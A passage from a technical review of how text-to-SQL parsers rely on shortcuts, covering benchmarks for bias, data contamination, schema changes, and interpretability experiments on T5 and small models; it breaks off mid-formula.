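Lent and colleagues warn that several factors can affect each score and that their tests can't isolate them. The column counts suggest that models reuse query patterns, and the sums suggest that they associate the word "total" with summing, but neither result is conclusive. One could test the association by asking for "credits" instead of "total credits" and renaming the column to match.

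### Judgemental words and demographic columns

Associations can also come from a language model's pretraining text, rather than from SQL training data. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering and Categorizing Social Biases in Text-to-SQL*, looked for links between judgemental words and groups of people. They found that Spider contains very little toxic language and almost no demographic terms, so a parser is unlikely to learn such links from it.

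The BiaSpider test set uses 607 Spider tables about people, which GPT-3 identified. Each table has seven added columns: ethnicity, religion, gender, sexuality, disability, age and politics. GPT-3 then inserted a judgemental word into questions about people, so that a question about a customer became one about a "worse" customer. The gold query stayed the same because the tables contain nothing about who is worse.

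The bias score is the share of generated queries that use a demographic column when the question doesn't refer to one. These are the scores for the simplest version of the test set:

| Parser | Negative words | Positive words | Comparatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 42.2% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| UNISAR with BART | 11.6% | 11.9% | 12.9% |
| PICARD with T5 | 9.5% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Some of these errors are in the SELECT clause. For the question about the worse customer, RAT-SQL selected gender, disability and age instead of the requested name, phone number and email address. Other errors look like stereotypes. When a school bus driver was described as "dumb", PICARD added the condition that ethnicity is "Black".

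Liu and colleagues interpret the scores as evidence of stereotypes learned in pre-training. The figures support a weaker conclusion, that parsers often use demographic columns nobody asked for. If the cause were a link between negative words and particular groups, positive words should produce different results, but the rates for the two are almost the same. The score also doesn't record which group a query singles out.

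A parser may simply be assigning some column to a word that matches nothing in the schema. PICARD's query about the driver also required the driver's name to be "Dumb". For a question about a "confident" employee, RAT-SQL joined two tables by matching employees' ethnicity with customers' fax numbers, which no stereotype would explain. After the change, an average table has 12.5 columns, 7 of them demographic, so a column chosen at random would be demographic 56% of the time.

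BiaSpider targets word associations but doesn't isolate them, because it doesn't compare judgemental words with neutral ones such as "tall" or "new". If neutral words led parsers to select demographic columns just as often, the judgement a word expresses would not be the cause.

### Has the model seen the benchmark?

A large language model's training data may have included Spider itself, a problem called data contamination. In *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5's results on Spider with its results on Termite, a new dataset of 202 queries over 10 hand-made databases. They encrypted Termite to keep it out of search engines and training data. Ten people who knew SQL chose the right query from three options about equally often for both datasets, 91% of the time for Spider and 94% for Termite.

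In their most direct test, Ranaldi and colleagues hid a quarter of the column names in each table and asked GPT-3.5 to fill them in. It restored 33.4% of the names on Spider and 13.2% on Termite. In two Spider databases, it restored every hidden name. The gap is large for datasets with similar shares of abbreviations and compound names, though Spider's names might still be easier to guess.

GPT-3.5 then wrote queries for both datasets, once with the full database description and once without the sample rows or the links between tables. A model that already knows a database should lose less accuracy when this information is missing. Ranaldi and colleagues ran each query on many randomly filled databases, so that a wrong query was less likely to pass as correct.

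| Difficulty | Spider, full | Termite, full | Spider, reduced | Termite, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90.1% | 74.0% | 91.1% | 62.0% |
| Medium | 77.2% | 67.1% | 72.7% | 63.7% |
| Hard | 48.8% | 28.3% | 48.7% | 22.7% |
| Extra hard | 30.9% | 31.1% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

GPT-3.5 did better on Spider than on Termite at every difficulty level except the highest. Removing information had a less consistent effect. Accuracy on medium questions fell slightly more on Spider than on Termite. The largest fall, 12 points, was on Termite's easy questions, but these need only one table, so the missing links between tables can't explain it. The cause may be the loss of the sample rows, or chance, since 12 points is only about six questions.

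These results are good evidence that GPT-3.5's training data included Spider's databases. They don't show that the model memorized the test questions with their gold queries, because no test prompted it to reproduce any. Ranaldi and colleagues note that Spider draws on public sources, so the training data could have included some of the schemas without the benchmark itself.

In *SPENCE*, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language models from 2024 and 2025 remembered the wording of benchmark questions. They had GPT-5 write ten rewordings of each question in four benchmarks, then ranked these by how much their grammatical structure differed from the original. On Spider, released in 2018, every model lost accuracy even on the closest rewordings and lost more than 10 points on the most distant ones. Accuracy hardly changed on BIRD, released in 2023. The losses on SParC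 and CoSQL, two conversational benchmarks from 2019, were in between.

To measure the trend, they used Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of observations:

τ = (n_c − n_d) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of observations, n_c is the number of pairs in which the more distant rewording has the better result relative to the original question, and n_d is the number in which it has the worse one. Ten ranks make 45 pairs, so if the more distant rewording does worse in 36 of them and better in the other 9, τ is (9 − 36)/45 = −0.6. The coefficient measures how steady a decline is, but not how large the decline is. The values for the three older benchmarks were mostly between −0.6 and −0.95, and those for BIRD were between −0.46 and −0.11.

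Safarzadeh and colleagues consider this consistent with memorisation. But Spider's questions repeat many column names, and a distant rewording probably removes more of them than a close one. If so, a model that relies on matching words would lose accuracy on Spider without having memorised anything. Errors in the rewordings are a smaller concern, because people judged that over 85% of a Spider sample kept the original meaning, with no clear difference between close and distant versions.

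The Spider results only partly fit SPENCE's own definition of contamination. By that definition, accuracy should stay steady under small changes and then fall sharply, but on Spider it fell from the start. Running the same test on Termite would help, because no model should have memorised its questions. If accuracy fell just as steeply there, the decline on Spider would be weak evidence of memorisation.

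### Examples in the prompt

A prompted model can also take a pattern from the worked examples it receives with the question. *Text-to-SQL Empowered by Large Language Models* (2023) measured the effect of adding one example to the prompt on Spider. With a plain-text prompt, the results were:

| Model | Exact match with one example | Gain | Execution accuracy with one example | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
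| GPT-4 | 63.4% | 22.0 points | 79.5% | 7.2 points |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 56.5% | 13.3 points | 73.1% | 1.2 points |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.1% | 23.4 points | 72.3% | 4.9 points |

Exact match rose at least three times as much as execution accuracy for every model. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from matching the style of the gold queries, and less from returning the right result more often. Matching that style is a form of pattern reuse, though here it raises the score.

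Liu and colleagues also tried three ways of choosing examples for GPT-3 on BiaSpider. For questions with negative words, its bias score was 10.5% and 10.2% with two of the methods and 8.8% with the third, which picks the example worded most like the question. They suggest that the third method tends to find a nearly identical question without the judgemental word, which leads the model to ignore the word. The difference is small, and they didn't vary anything else in the prompts that might show what the model copied.

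*EPI-SQL* (2024) reports that language models make the same mistakes on questions with a similar structure even when the prompt contains no examples, so these patterns of error must come from training. It attributes another group of errors to the schema of a baseball database, which has 341 columns, some with ambiguous names.

None of these experiments measures how often a model copies a column or an aggregate that the question doesn't require. A test could give a model the same question after two different examples, only one of which has a query containing AVG. If the question doesn't require an average, any increase in the use of AVG after that example would come from the example. Using the same column names in both examples would help separate copied aggregates from copied columns.

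## What changes to the database schema reveal

A parser that reuses a remembered pattern can keep giving right answers as long as the schema looks the way it did in training. To test whether a parser does this, researchers can keep the question fixed, change the schema, and work out how the correct query changes.

### One question, four changes

For the singer table and the question "What is the average age of singers from the UK?", four changes have these effects:

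| Change to the schema | Correct query afterwards |
|---|---|
| Add a column, debut_age | `SELECT AVG(age) FROM singer WHERE country = 'UK'` (unchanged) |
| Rename age to years_old | `SELECT AVG(years_old) FROM singer WHERE country = 'UK'` |
| Move age and songs_sold to a new table, details | `SELECT AVG(d.age) FROM singer AS s JOIN details AS d ON s.id = d.id WHERE s.country = 'UK'` |
| Remove age | None, so the parser should decline to answer |

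A parser that accepts any column with "age" in its name may switch to debut_age. A parser that relies on matching words may miss the right column once it is renamed years_old. If age is removed, a parser that has learned to put some numeric column inside AVG may return the average of songs_sold. Results on the split table are harder to interpret, because the new query needs a join, and a parser that is merely bad at joins will fail too.

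A schema change can also make a shortcut's wrong answer correct. "How many songs has Adele sold?" requires the number stored in the songs_sold column, but if the database instead had a table with one row per sale, COUNT would be correct. The parser with the "how many" rule writes COUNT for both schemas, so testing it only on the second would not reveal the shortcut.

### Changes that should make no difference

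*MT-Teql* (Ma and Wang, 2020) tests parsers without a gold query, using a method borrowed from software testing. A tester who doesn't know the value of sin(x) can still check that it equals sin(π − x). Similarly, a parser's query should stay the same if someone reorders the columns or renames one that the query doesn't use. Ma and Wang used eight kinds of schema change and four kinds of question change to produce 62,430 test inputs from Spider's 1,034 development questions. The inconsistency rate is the share of these inputs for which the parser's query differs from its query for the original input.

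| Schema change | Average of five parsers | IRNet | RAT-SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder columns | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.04% |
| Rename an unused column | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Add a column | 1.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Remove an unused column | 1.8% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Move an unused column to its own table | 3.4% | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| Remove a declared link between tables | 4.3% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| Merge two tables | 5.1% | 6.6% | 4.9% |

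These rates are low, especially compared with the 23.3% for replacing aggregate words in the question with synonyms. IRNet reads the columns as a sequence, which probably explains why their order affects it more than it affects RAT-SQL.

A parser can be consistent without being accurate, though. The five parsers matched only 22% to 55% of Spider's gold queries, and a parser that always selected `name` would score perfectly on most of these tests. The low rates are evidence against shortcuts based on column order or irrelevant columns, but not against other shortcuts. The added columns were also mild distractors. They were taken from a knowledge graph, such as an `engine` column for a table of cars, and were not chosen to resemble what the question asked for.

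Ma and Wang (2022) later tested nine systems and found 15,433 inconsistencies, about 2.7% of tests if every system ran on every input. Retraining on changed inputs removed 46.5% of the errors. In the earlier experiments, doubling IRNet's training set with changed inputs cut its overall inconsistency rate from 4.0% to 1.9% and its rate for reordered columns from 2.1% to 0.5%. Its accuracy on Spider barely changed, from 52.8% to 52.6%, so relying on column order had contributed little to that accuracy.

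### Columns that resemble the right one

Distractor columns do far more damage when people choose them to be confusing. *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models Against Natural and Realistic Adversarial Table Perturbation* (Pi, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ADVETA, a benchmark with two altered versions of each table. In the first, annotators replaced column names with others that mean the same in that table. In the second, they added columns that are closely associated with an existing one but not interchangeable with it, such as profits alongside sales. For each column, they picked three to five additions from a list of 20.

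One question asks for the names and citizenships of the students with the top three scores. After annotators added Instructor Name and Grade to the table, a parser returned Instructor Name as an extra column and sorted by Grade instead of Score. Matching words in the question to column names could explain the extra column, since "names" partly matches both Student Name and Instructor Name. It doesn't explain the sorting error, because "scores" matches Score, not Grade.

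| Parser | Dataset | Original tables | Replaced names | Added columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuoRAT | Spider | 69.9% | 23.8% | 36.4% |
| ETA | Spider | 70.8% | 27.6% | 39.9% |
| SQLova | WikiSQL | 81.6% | 27.2% | 66.2% |
| CESQL | WikiSQL | 84.3% | 52.2% | 71.2% |
| SQUALL | WikiTableQuestions | 44.1% | 22.8% | 32.9% |

When two conversational datasets were included, replacing names reduced accuracy by an average of 53.1% relative to the original score, and adding columns reduced it by 25.6%.

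Neither change makes the gold query longer or more complex, so the parsers didn't fail at writing SQL. Choosing a column became harder, though. Pi and colleagues counted 683 distinct column meanings in the Spider tables with additions, compared with 144 before. Even a sound parser would make more mistakes with that many candidates. Adding an equal number of unrelated columns would show how much of the loss comes from the added columns' resemblance to the original ones.

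Replacing column names gives better evidence of a shortcut than adding columns does, because it removes the matching word without changing the number of columns. The results agree with those from Spider-Syn, but accuracy falls further. One likely reason is that ADVETA renames many columns at once, while Spider-Syn usually changes one word or phrase in a question.

### When the correct query changes too

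In the tests so far, a parser could often succeed by writing the same query as before, apart from a new name. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Schema Generalizability of Text-to-SQL*, looked at changes that call for a different query. Their example is "How many singers are there?", which has three correct answers for three schemas:

```sql
SELECT count(*) FROM singer
SELECT count(distinct singer) FROM song
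SELECT count(*) FROM people WHERE identity = 'singer'
```

The first experiment tested how much of a query's structure a model can predict from the question alone, where structure means the SQL keywords, any nesting, and whether the SELECT clause has an aggregate. A BERT model given only the question predicted all of this correctly for 86.1% of Spider's development questions, compared with 87.3% for a model also given the schema. This partial-input test, which removes the schema instead of the question, shows that a parser rarely needs the schema to choose a query's structure on Spider. It doesn't show that parsers would fail to use the schema if they needed it.

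To test that, Li and colleagues changed Spider's schemas automatically. They merged two tables, turned a table into a value in a column, or converted a link between tables into a table of its own, or the reverse. A program updated the gold queries to match, and about 90% of the new queries returned the same result as the old ones. These are the exact match scores:

| Parser | Original Spider | Schema changed, same gold query | Schema changed, different gold query |
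|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL | 69.8% | 67.7% | 44.7% |
| LGESQL | 70.6% | 67.4% | 45.1% |
| T5 | 59.1% | 49.2% | 24.8% |
| T5 with PICARD | 67.6% | 56.4% | 27.0% |

The last column understates the effect because about a third of its questions had no suitable variant, so Li and colleagues used the originals. If RAT-SQL got 70% of the originals right, its accuracy on the questions that changed was about 32%. Li and colleagues blame the two T5 parsers' losses in the middle column on the clumsy table names their program produced.

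Some of the drop must come from harder queries and errors in the generated queries. Two further results suggest that familiarity also matters. RAT-SQL scored 98.2% on its own training questions, but 60.8% on the same questions with altered schemas. All the parsers also failed on nearly every example in which a table had become a value, as in the third singer query. Li and colleagues checked a sample of 100 training examples and found none in which the thing the question asked about was a value in a column.

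Adding altered examples to the training data, one for every five originals, raised RAT-SQL's score on the changed queries from 44.7% to 67.2%. When the added examples had new schemas but kept their old gold queries, the score rose only to 45.2%. The parser could therefore write the harder queries but had lacked training on them. However, the same program generated the training and test examples, so some of the improvement may come from learning that program's patterns.

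*Dr.Spider* (Chang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) has 17 robustness tests, three of which change the database. One replaces column names with synonyms, and another replaces them with abbreviations, such as rank-pts for ranking-points. Because of Ma and Wang's results, Chang and colleagues kept only questions whose gold query uses a renamed column. When winner_name became champ_name, PICARD no longer handled "3 youngest winners" correctly.

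The third test stores the same information in a different form. For example, it splits a full name into a first name and a last name, or replaces an age with a birth year. Some of these changes make the query longer, but others would expose a shortcut without lengthening it. If the singer table had birth_year instead of age, a parser would have to sort in ascending order to find the oldest singer. A parser that had learned to translate "oldest" as descending order would return the youngest.

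The most robust parser lost 14.0% of its accuracy overall and 50.7% on the hardest of the 17 tests. Both figures come from the full benchmark, which also changes questions and queries, so they don't measure sensitivity to schema changes alone.

### Changes to BIRD's tables and columns

*EvoSchema* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of schema changes. The team started from BIRD and added, removed, renamed, split and merged columns, then did the same with tables. GPT-3.5 suggested new names, and GPT-4 planned how to split and merge tables. Around 30% of the split and merged tables were of low quality, so five annotators checked and corrected the gold queries for the test set.

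Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned four open models with seven or eight billion parameters (Code Llama, Mistral, Llama 3 and SQLCoder) and prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without fine-tuning them. None of these models is current. The table gives execution accuracy for GPT-4 and for two versions of Code Llama, one trained only on BIRD's original schemas and the other on both the original and altered schemas.

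| Change | Test questions | Code Llama, original schemas | Code Llama, varied schemas | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,068 | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Add columns | 846 | 57% | 55% | 46% |
| Remove unneeded columns | 1,076 | 59% | 57% | 47% |
| Rename columns | 947 | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Split columns | 37 | 41% | 62% | 46% |
| Merge columns | 44 | 70% | 70% | 68% |
| Add tables | 1,014 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
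| Rename tables | 1,063 | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Split tables | 824 | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Merge tables | 569 | 43% | 45% | 45% |

The rows cover different questions because Zhang and colleagues dropped those whose gold query didn't run on the rebuilt database. Small differences between rows therefore mean little. The results for split and merged columns come from about 40 questions each.

Adding columns lowered Code Llama's score by only one point, although half the queries had four or more new columns in their tables. This result agrees with MT-Teql but not with ADVETA. GPT-3.5 was instructed not to add columns similar in meaning to the existing ones, so the new columns were probably easier to reject than ADVETA's.

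### Joining every table in the prompt

Adding tables to the schema lowered Code Llama's accuracy from 58% to 40%, even though the gold query stayed the same and the parser didn't have to write anything harder. The evidence for a shortcut is unusually good here. When Zhang and colleagues read the errors, they found that the fine-tuned models tended to join all the tables they received, relevant or not. In the original training data, the prompt contained only the tables that the gold query used, so a parser that joined everything always chose the right tables without having to work out which ones the question needed.

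The F1 scores for table selection are consistent with a parser that uses every table in the prompt. If a question needs two of four tables, such a parser has a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 2 × (1/2 × 1)/(1/2 + 1) = 0.67. If the question needs one of three, the score is 0.5. Code Llama's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58, between those two values. The score of GPT-4, which had no such training, fell only from 0.89 to 0.86.

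Zhang and colleagues also retrained Code Llama on the original questions with irrelevant tables added to the prompt. Its score on the test with added tables rose to 0.88, almost as high as after training on the full range of altered schemas. Breaking the correlation in the training data removed most of the error. But giving a parser the full schema during training wouldn't create this correlation, so the result is more informative about one way of preparing training data than about parsers in general.

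The results for split tables are less clear. Code Llama's accuracy fell by 20 points, but the new gold queries often need more joins. GPT-4 lost no accuracy on the same test, so at least one model could handle the longer queries. However, GPT-4 had an advantage because it had planned the splits and drafted the new gold queries itself. When people judged a sample of up to 200 questions per change, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 62% to 57% on split tables, and Code Llama's fell from 65% to 48%. Code Llama's loss is probably due in part to the harder queries, with the rest due to its narrow training.

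### What training on varied schemas changes

To vary the training data, Zhang and colleagues paired each BIRD question with several schemas and the matching queries, so that a parser couldn't learn one fixed query per question. With this training, Code Llama gained 18 points on added tables, 8 on split tables and 21 on split columns, though the split-column gain amounts to about eight questions.

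The training did not help with the simpler changes, and sometimes it hurt. Llama 3 fell from 55% to 51% on BIRD's original schemas and from 52% to 49% with added columns. In one case, a model trained on varied schemas added the condition `TransactionID BETWEEN 1 AND 1000`, which the question did not call for. In another, it answered "Which group does superhero A-Bomb belong to?" with `team_affiliation`, while the gold query returns `race`. If `team_affiliation` was one of the added columns, the change may have given the question a second reasonable answer.

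Adding examples to the prompt helped less. Three examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on split columns from 46% to 59% in the human evaluation, but they made little difference or lowered accuracy for most other schema changes. Splitting a name or a date works much the same way in every database, so an example of one split helps with others.

### When a needed column is missing

Training a parser only on examples that end in a query doesn't teach it to decline. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed columns or tables that the gold query uses and trained Code Llama to respond that the schema was insufficient.

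The parser refused and gave the correct reason for 84.0% of the questions with a missing column and 83.9% of those with a missing table. In another 5.0% of the missing-column cases, it refused but blamed a missing table, and in the remaining 11% or so it wrote a query anyway. Those queries would be worth checking for default columns, but the published results include only their number.

The parser also refused 7.8% of the original questions, all of which it could have answered. The rate was 8.3% with unneeded columns removed, but only 0.4% with added tables and 0.3% with split tables. This pattern would make sense if the parser had learned a new shortcut of refusing when the schema is small, which it may have done because training examples with a missing table have fewer tables in the prompt. Merged tables don't quite fit this explanation, since merging also reduces the number of tables,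 yet the parser refused only 5.0% of those questions.

*SeaD*, an earlier parser for WikiSQL, treats a missing column differently. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SeaD*, altered the schema at random each time the parser saw a training example, a procedure they call erosion:

1. They shuffled the order of the columns.
2. They removed each column with a probability of 0.1.
3. They added columns from other tables in the training data.
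4. They updated the gold query to match.

SeaD's queries refer to columns by number. For "Which week had an attendance of 53,677", the original query selects column 0, week, where column 4, attendance, equals 53,677. In one altered version, attendance is column 0 and week is missing. The new gold query selects a marker for an unknown column where column 0 equals 53,677. The parser thus learns to mark a missing column and still write the rest of the query. If each column is removed with probability 0.1, a query that uses two columns loses at least one of them 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the time, unless an addition restores it.

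Shuffling the columns makes their position useless as a cue. In the log-odds formula that Matton and colleagues derived, let Y = 1 mean that a column is the right one to select, and let s be its position. Under random order, the right column is as likely as any other to be in a given position, so P(s | Y = 1) equals P(s | Y = 0). Their ratio is 1, and λ(s) = log 1 = 0. The other columns in the table are harder to neutralise as a cue. If tables with an opponent and an attendance column usually come with questions about the week, a parser can select the week column based on the presence of those two. Removing and adding columns weakens that link, but most of the other columns remain.

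SeaD matched 84.7% of WikiSQL's test queries, compared with 83.8% for HydraNet, a parser that uses neither table contents nor extra annotation. The two parsers differ in several other ways; for example, SeaD is also trained to restore the order of shuffled columns and values. Both were also tested on ordinary WikiSQL tables, so the scores don't measure how well erosion protects a parser when the schema changes.

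### Automated searches for failures

All of these tests depend on someone thinking of a change that might make a parser fail. *Beyond Static Rules* (Wang, Chi and colleagues, July 2026) describes SAGE, a system that looks for such changes automatically. It starts from questions that a parser answers correctly. A language model, Qwen3-32B, predicts what might make the parser fail and alters the question or the schema to match. The same model then checks that the correct result hasn't changed. If the parser fails, the system writes a general description of the failure and adds it to a collection that guides later attempts. The collection starts with known weaknesses from Dr.Spider, Spider-Syn and ADVETA.

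The exposure rate is the share of correctly answered questions for which SAGE finds at least one change that makes the parser fail:

| Parser | BIRD, fixed list of weaknesses | BIRD, SAGE | Spider, fixed list of weaknesses | Spider, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 54.1% | 84.5% | 52.2% | 66.3% |
| Inf-rl-qwen-32B | 45.8% | 69.0% | 27.1% | 48.1% |
| OmniSQL-32B | 52.1% | 77.5% | 40.1% | 61.0% |

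These parsers are much newer than those in the other experiments, but they are still fragile under small changes. However, the rates are high partly because SAGE can try many times. On BIRD, it needed five to seven attempts per failure. If a single change had a 15% chance of causing a failure, ten independent changes would cause at least one about 1 − 0.85¹⁰ = 80% of the time. A parser with an exposure rate of 77% may therefore handle most individual changes correctly. Some of the failures may also be faulty alterations that the checking model missed, and the rates combine schema changes with question changes.

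Fine-tuning a smaller model on 1,500 of the generated examples removed some of its failures. The collection's descriptions of why a parser failed are less reliable, because they are a language model's guesses. Researchers could still use the original and altered inputs to test those guesses. For instance, if SAGE attributes an error to a distracting column, they could add that column to the table, ask other questions about it, and see whether the parser selects the column again.

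## Tracing the question's influence inside the model

SAGE and the other schema tests compare a parser's outputs, but two parsers can write the same query for different reasons. Given the question "How many singers are from Spain?", one parser may write COUNT because the table has one row per singer, while another may write it because the question contains "how many". To tell them apart by their outputs, a tester has to find a question for which they write different queries. Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also examine how it produces the query.

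### Probing, patching and ablation

Probing means training a small classifier to predict a property, such as whether a column belongs in the query, from a model's internal vectors. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (2025) uses one classifier per layer to predict the token at which schema linking goes wrong. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but the model may not use it.

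Activation patching tests whether the model uses information from the question. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as "What is Adele's age?" and "What is Adele's country?", then copies an internal vector from the first run into the second and checks whether the output changes. If the model now selects age for the second question, that vector affects the choice of column.

Ablation switches off part of the model, usually by replacing that part's output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. If accuracy falls, the model needed that part, though perhaps for something other than the behaviour under study.

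### Erasing the question in a T5 parser

*On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models* (Shao and Nakashole, 2024) applied these methods to a Spider-trained version of T5-large, a language model with about 770 million parameters. The model takes the question and schema as one sequence of tokens, and its encoder produces a vector for each token that also reflects the other tokens. The model's output matches 66.9% of the gold queries in Spider's development set.

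In the main experiment, Shao and Nakashole set the embeddings for part of the input, the vectors that enter the encoder, to zero. They then measured the probability the model gave to the correct column at the point in the query where it belongs. They did the same for SQL keywords and operators.

| Part of the input erased | Confidence in the correct column | Confidence in the correct keyword or operator |
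|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Whole schema | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| Only the correct column's name | 0.39 | not measured |
| Schema except the correct column | 0.90 | not measured |
| Question and schema | 0.01 | 0.04 |

This parser uses the question, since its confidence in the correct column falls to 0.25 without it. Without the schema, confidence is 0.41, probably because the model can copy column names from the question. The 0.25 without the question must come from the schema and the part of the query already written. Some of it could come from the model favoring certain columns by default, but we can't tell from an average whether the model was nearly certain of a few columns or slightly inclined towards many.

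Shao and Nakashole then erased the question again and restored single vectors from the normal run. In one example, the query so far was `SELECT song_name FROM singer WHERE` and the correct next column was age. Restoring the vector for the age column at any layer brought back the correct prediction, while restoring almost any other vector did not.

Across the dataset, restoring the correct column's final encoder vectors raised average confidence to 0.68, while restoring the question's final vectors raised it only to 0.57. The restored column vectors differ from the ones they replaced only because the question was present when the encoder produced them. So by the end of the encoder, a column's vectors contain much of what the question implies about that column.

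### Two routes from the question to the query

The decoder can draw on the question directly, or indirectly through the column vectors. Shao and Nakashole blocked each route by removing the attention between the relevant tokens. They tried two methods, setting the weights to zero and redistributing them to the rest of the input.

| Blocked route | Confidence in the correct column, weights set to zero | Confidence in the correct column, weights redistributed |
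|---|---|---|
| Question to columns, in the encoder | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Question to decoder | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Either route can partly replace the other, so an experiment that blocked only the decoder's direct route could give the false impression that the question hardly affects which columns the model selects.

The direct route matters much more for the rest of the query. When the model wrote whole queries without it, exact match accuracy fell from 66.9% to 7.1%. Shao and Nakashole read 50 of the resulting queries and found 31 missing or wrong aggregates, 21 missing or wrong conditions or orderings, six uses of `*` where a column should be, and only two valid columns in the wrong place.

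In this model, an unrequested aggregate and an irrelevant column may have different internal causes. The experiment doesn't show which words in the question determine the aggregate, because blocking the question removes "how many" along with any other words that might show that the answer is a number already stored in the database.

### The case against spurious correlations

Shao and Nakashole conclude that the model learned "meaningful knowledge" and wasn't merely exploiting spurious correlations, partly because its encoder seems to do schema linking. In one attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) in the encoder's last layer, columns that belong in the query direct 73% of their attention to the question, compared with 6% for other columns. A simple classifier that used only attention weights found the relevant columns with an F1 score of 0.86. The full model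 scored 0.92, and a rule that picks every column whose exact name appears in the question scored 0.60.

They also point to what happened when they cut off the decoder's upper layers from the query written so far. The model often replaced SQL with English of the same meaning. For "List the title of all cartoons in alphabetical order", it wrote

```sql
SELECT title FROM cartoon arranged alphabetically
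```

where the gold query has `ORDER BY title`. This kind of error, which also includes text values without quotation marks, occurred 21 times in the 50 queries they read. Nobody had trained the model on such mixtures of SQL and English, so they take this as evidence that it connects SQL operations with their meanings.

These results are good evidence that the model does more than look for exact names, but weaker evidence against other shortcuts. For example, a model can connect "how many" with counting, and even write "number of" in place of COUNT, without checking whether the table already stores the number.

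The exact-name rule is also easy to beat, because it misses more than half of the relevant columns. Shao and Nakashole found that, of 1,436 correctly predicted columns, 791 had names that matched the question exactly, 443 matched partially, and 202 didn't match at all. Overlapping words could therefore have helped with 86% of them. A probe also recovered exact matches between question words and column names from the encoder's vectors, with an F1 score of 0.89. The score was 0.87 for T5 before any text-to-SQL training, so the model had this information without the match labels that RAT-SQL receives.

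Blocking the encoder's route from question to columns by setting the weights to zero lowered average confidence to 0.95 for columns with an exact match, 0.86 for those with a partial match and 0.85 for those with none. This suggests that the model relies on this route least for columns named in the question, as one would expect if the decoder can copy their names.

### What the T5 measurements leave out

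The confidence scores cover only predictions that were correct before any erasure, which for columns was 1,436 out of 2,002 (72%). Shortcut errors, such as selecting Name when the question asks for a song's name, are most likely to be among the other 566. When testing a column's own vectors, Shao and Nakashole also left out any column whose name appears more than once in the schema. This excludes cases like the two "model" columns in the car database, where the parser can't choose the right column by matching names.

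The decoder also received the correct preceding part of the query at every step, which can help it predict the next column without the question. After `SELECT AVG(`, for example, a text column such as country is unlikely, whatever the question asks. The decoder has even more context when it predicts columns in a WHERE clause, because the SELECT clause and the table names come before them. The averages combine columns from all clauses, so they may understate how much the model depends on the question when it first chooses what to return.

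This helps explain how confidence in the correct column can stay at 0.91 while accuracy on whole queries falls to 7.1%. Small losses also accumulate. If a query requires ten independent choices, each with a 0.85 chance of being right, all ten are right only about 20% of the time.

Zeroing the question, like leaving it empty, gives the model abnormal input, which may account for some of the drop in confidence. Shao and Nakashole used zeros because random noise, the usual choice in this kind of experiment, rarely changed the predictions. Substituting vectors from another real question would avoid this problem. It would also directly test the first condition for a shortcut error by showing whether the selected column changes when the relevant words do.

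### A model that copied column names

*TinySQL* replaces names with other names instead of zeros, and also controls the training data. Its dataset has five levels. Queries at the first level only select columns from one table, and the other levels add sorting, aggregates, conditions and joins. A program generates questions such as "show me the type and date from the orders table" from templates. In the basic version, which covers the first three levels, questions use the exact names in the schema. In the synonym version, modelled partly on Spider-Syn, the program replaces 80% of the table names and half of the column names in the questions, such as "earnings" for salary.

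The team trained three small models on these data and measured exact match accuracy:

| Model | Level 1, exact names | Level 1, synonyms | Level 3, exact names | Level 3, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, 33 million parameters | 98.8% | 93.0% | 94.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.4% |

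The TinyStories model trained on level one with exact names took column names from the question and table names from the schema. For example, a question might ask for "type and date" from a table with columns called type and date. If "date" is changed to "price" in the question, a model that copies from the question will select price, although the table has no such column. If the column is instead renamed price in the schema, the model will still select date. The team gives no accuracy figures for this test, so it isn't clear how consistently the model did this.

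Since the names in the question and schema matched in training, copying from either gave the same loss. The format may explain why the model copied column names from the question and table names from the schema. The gold query lists columns in the same order as the question, which can differ from the order in the schema, so the model can copy the list from the question without reordering it. The table name always follows CREATE TABLE in the schema, but its position in the question depends on the template.

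Copying column names from the question fails when the question uses a synonym such as "earnings", because the database has no column with that name. If each column name has an independent 50% chance of being replaced, a model that copies gets all the names in a three-column query right only 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. The small model scored 93.0% on level-one synonyms, so it must have learned to connect the two vocabularies. The same program generated its training and test questions, so it may only have learned a list of synonyms, which would be of little use for words the program never used.

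The synonym version doesn't remove the "how many" shortcut. *TinySQL* mentions the link between "how many" and COUNT as one of the systematic patterns that make text-to-SQL convenient to study. The program chooses the aggregate first and then a phrase for it, so training on these data doesn't teach a model that "how many" can also refer to a stored number.

### Circuits in the small models

The team then looked for circuits, the parts of a network that are enough to perform a task. They compared a clean prompt with a corrupted one in which a single word, such as a column name, had changed. An edge is a connection between two components of the model. To score it, one gives that edge its value from the corrupted run and leaves the rest of the clean run alone:

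L = (ℓ(clean, edge patched) − ℓ(corrupted)) / (ℓ(clean) − ℓ(corrupted))

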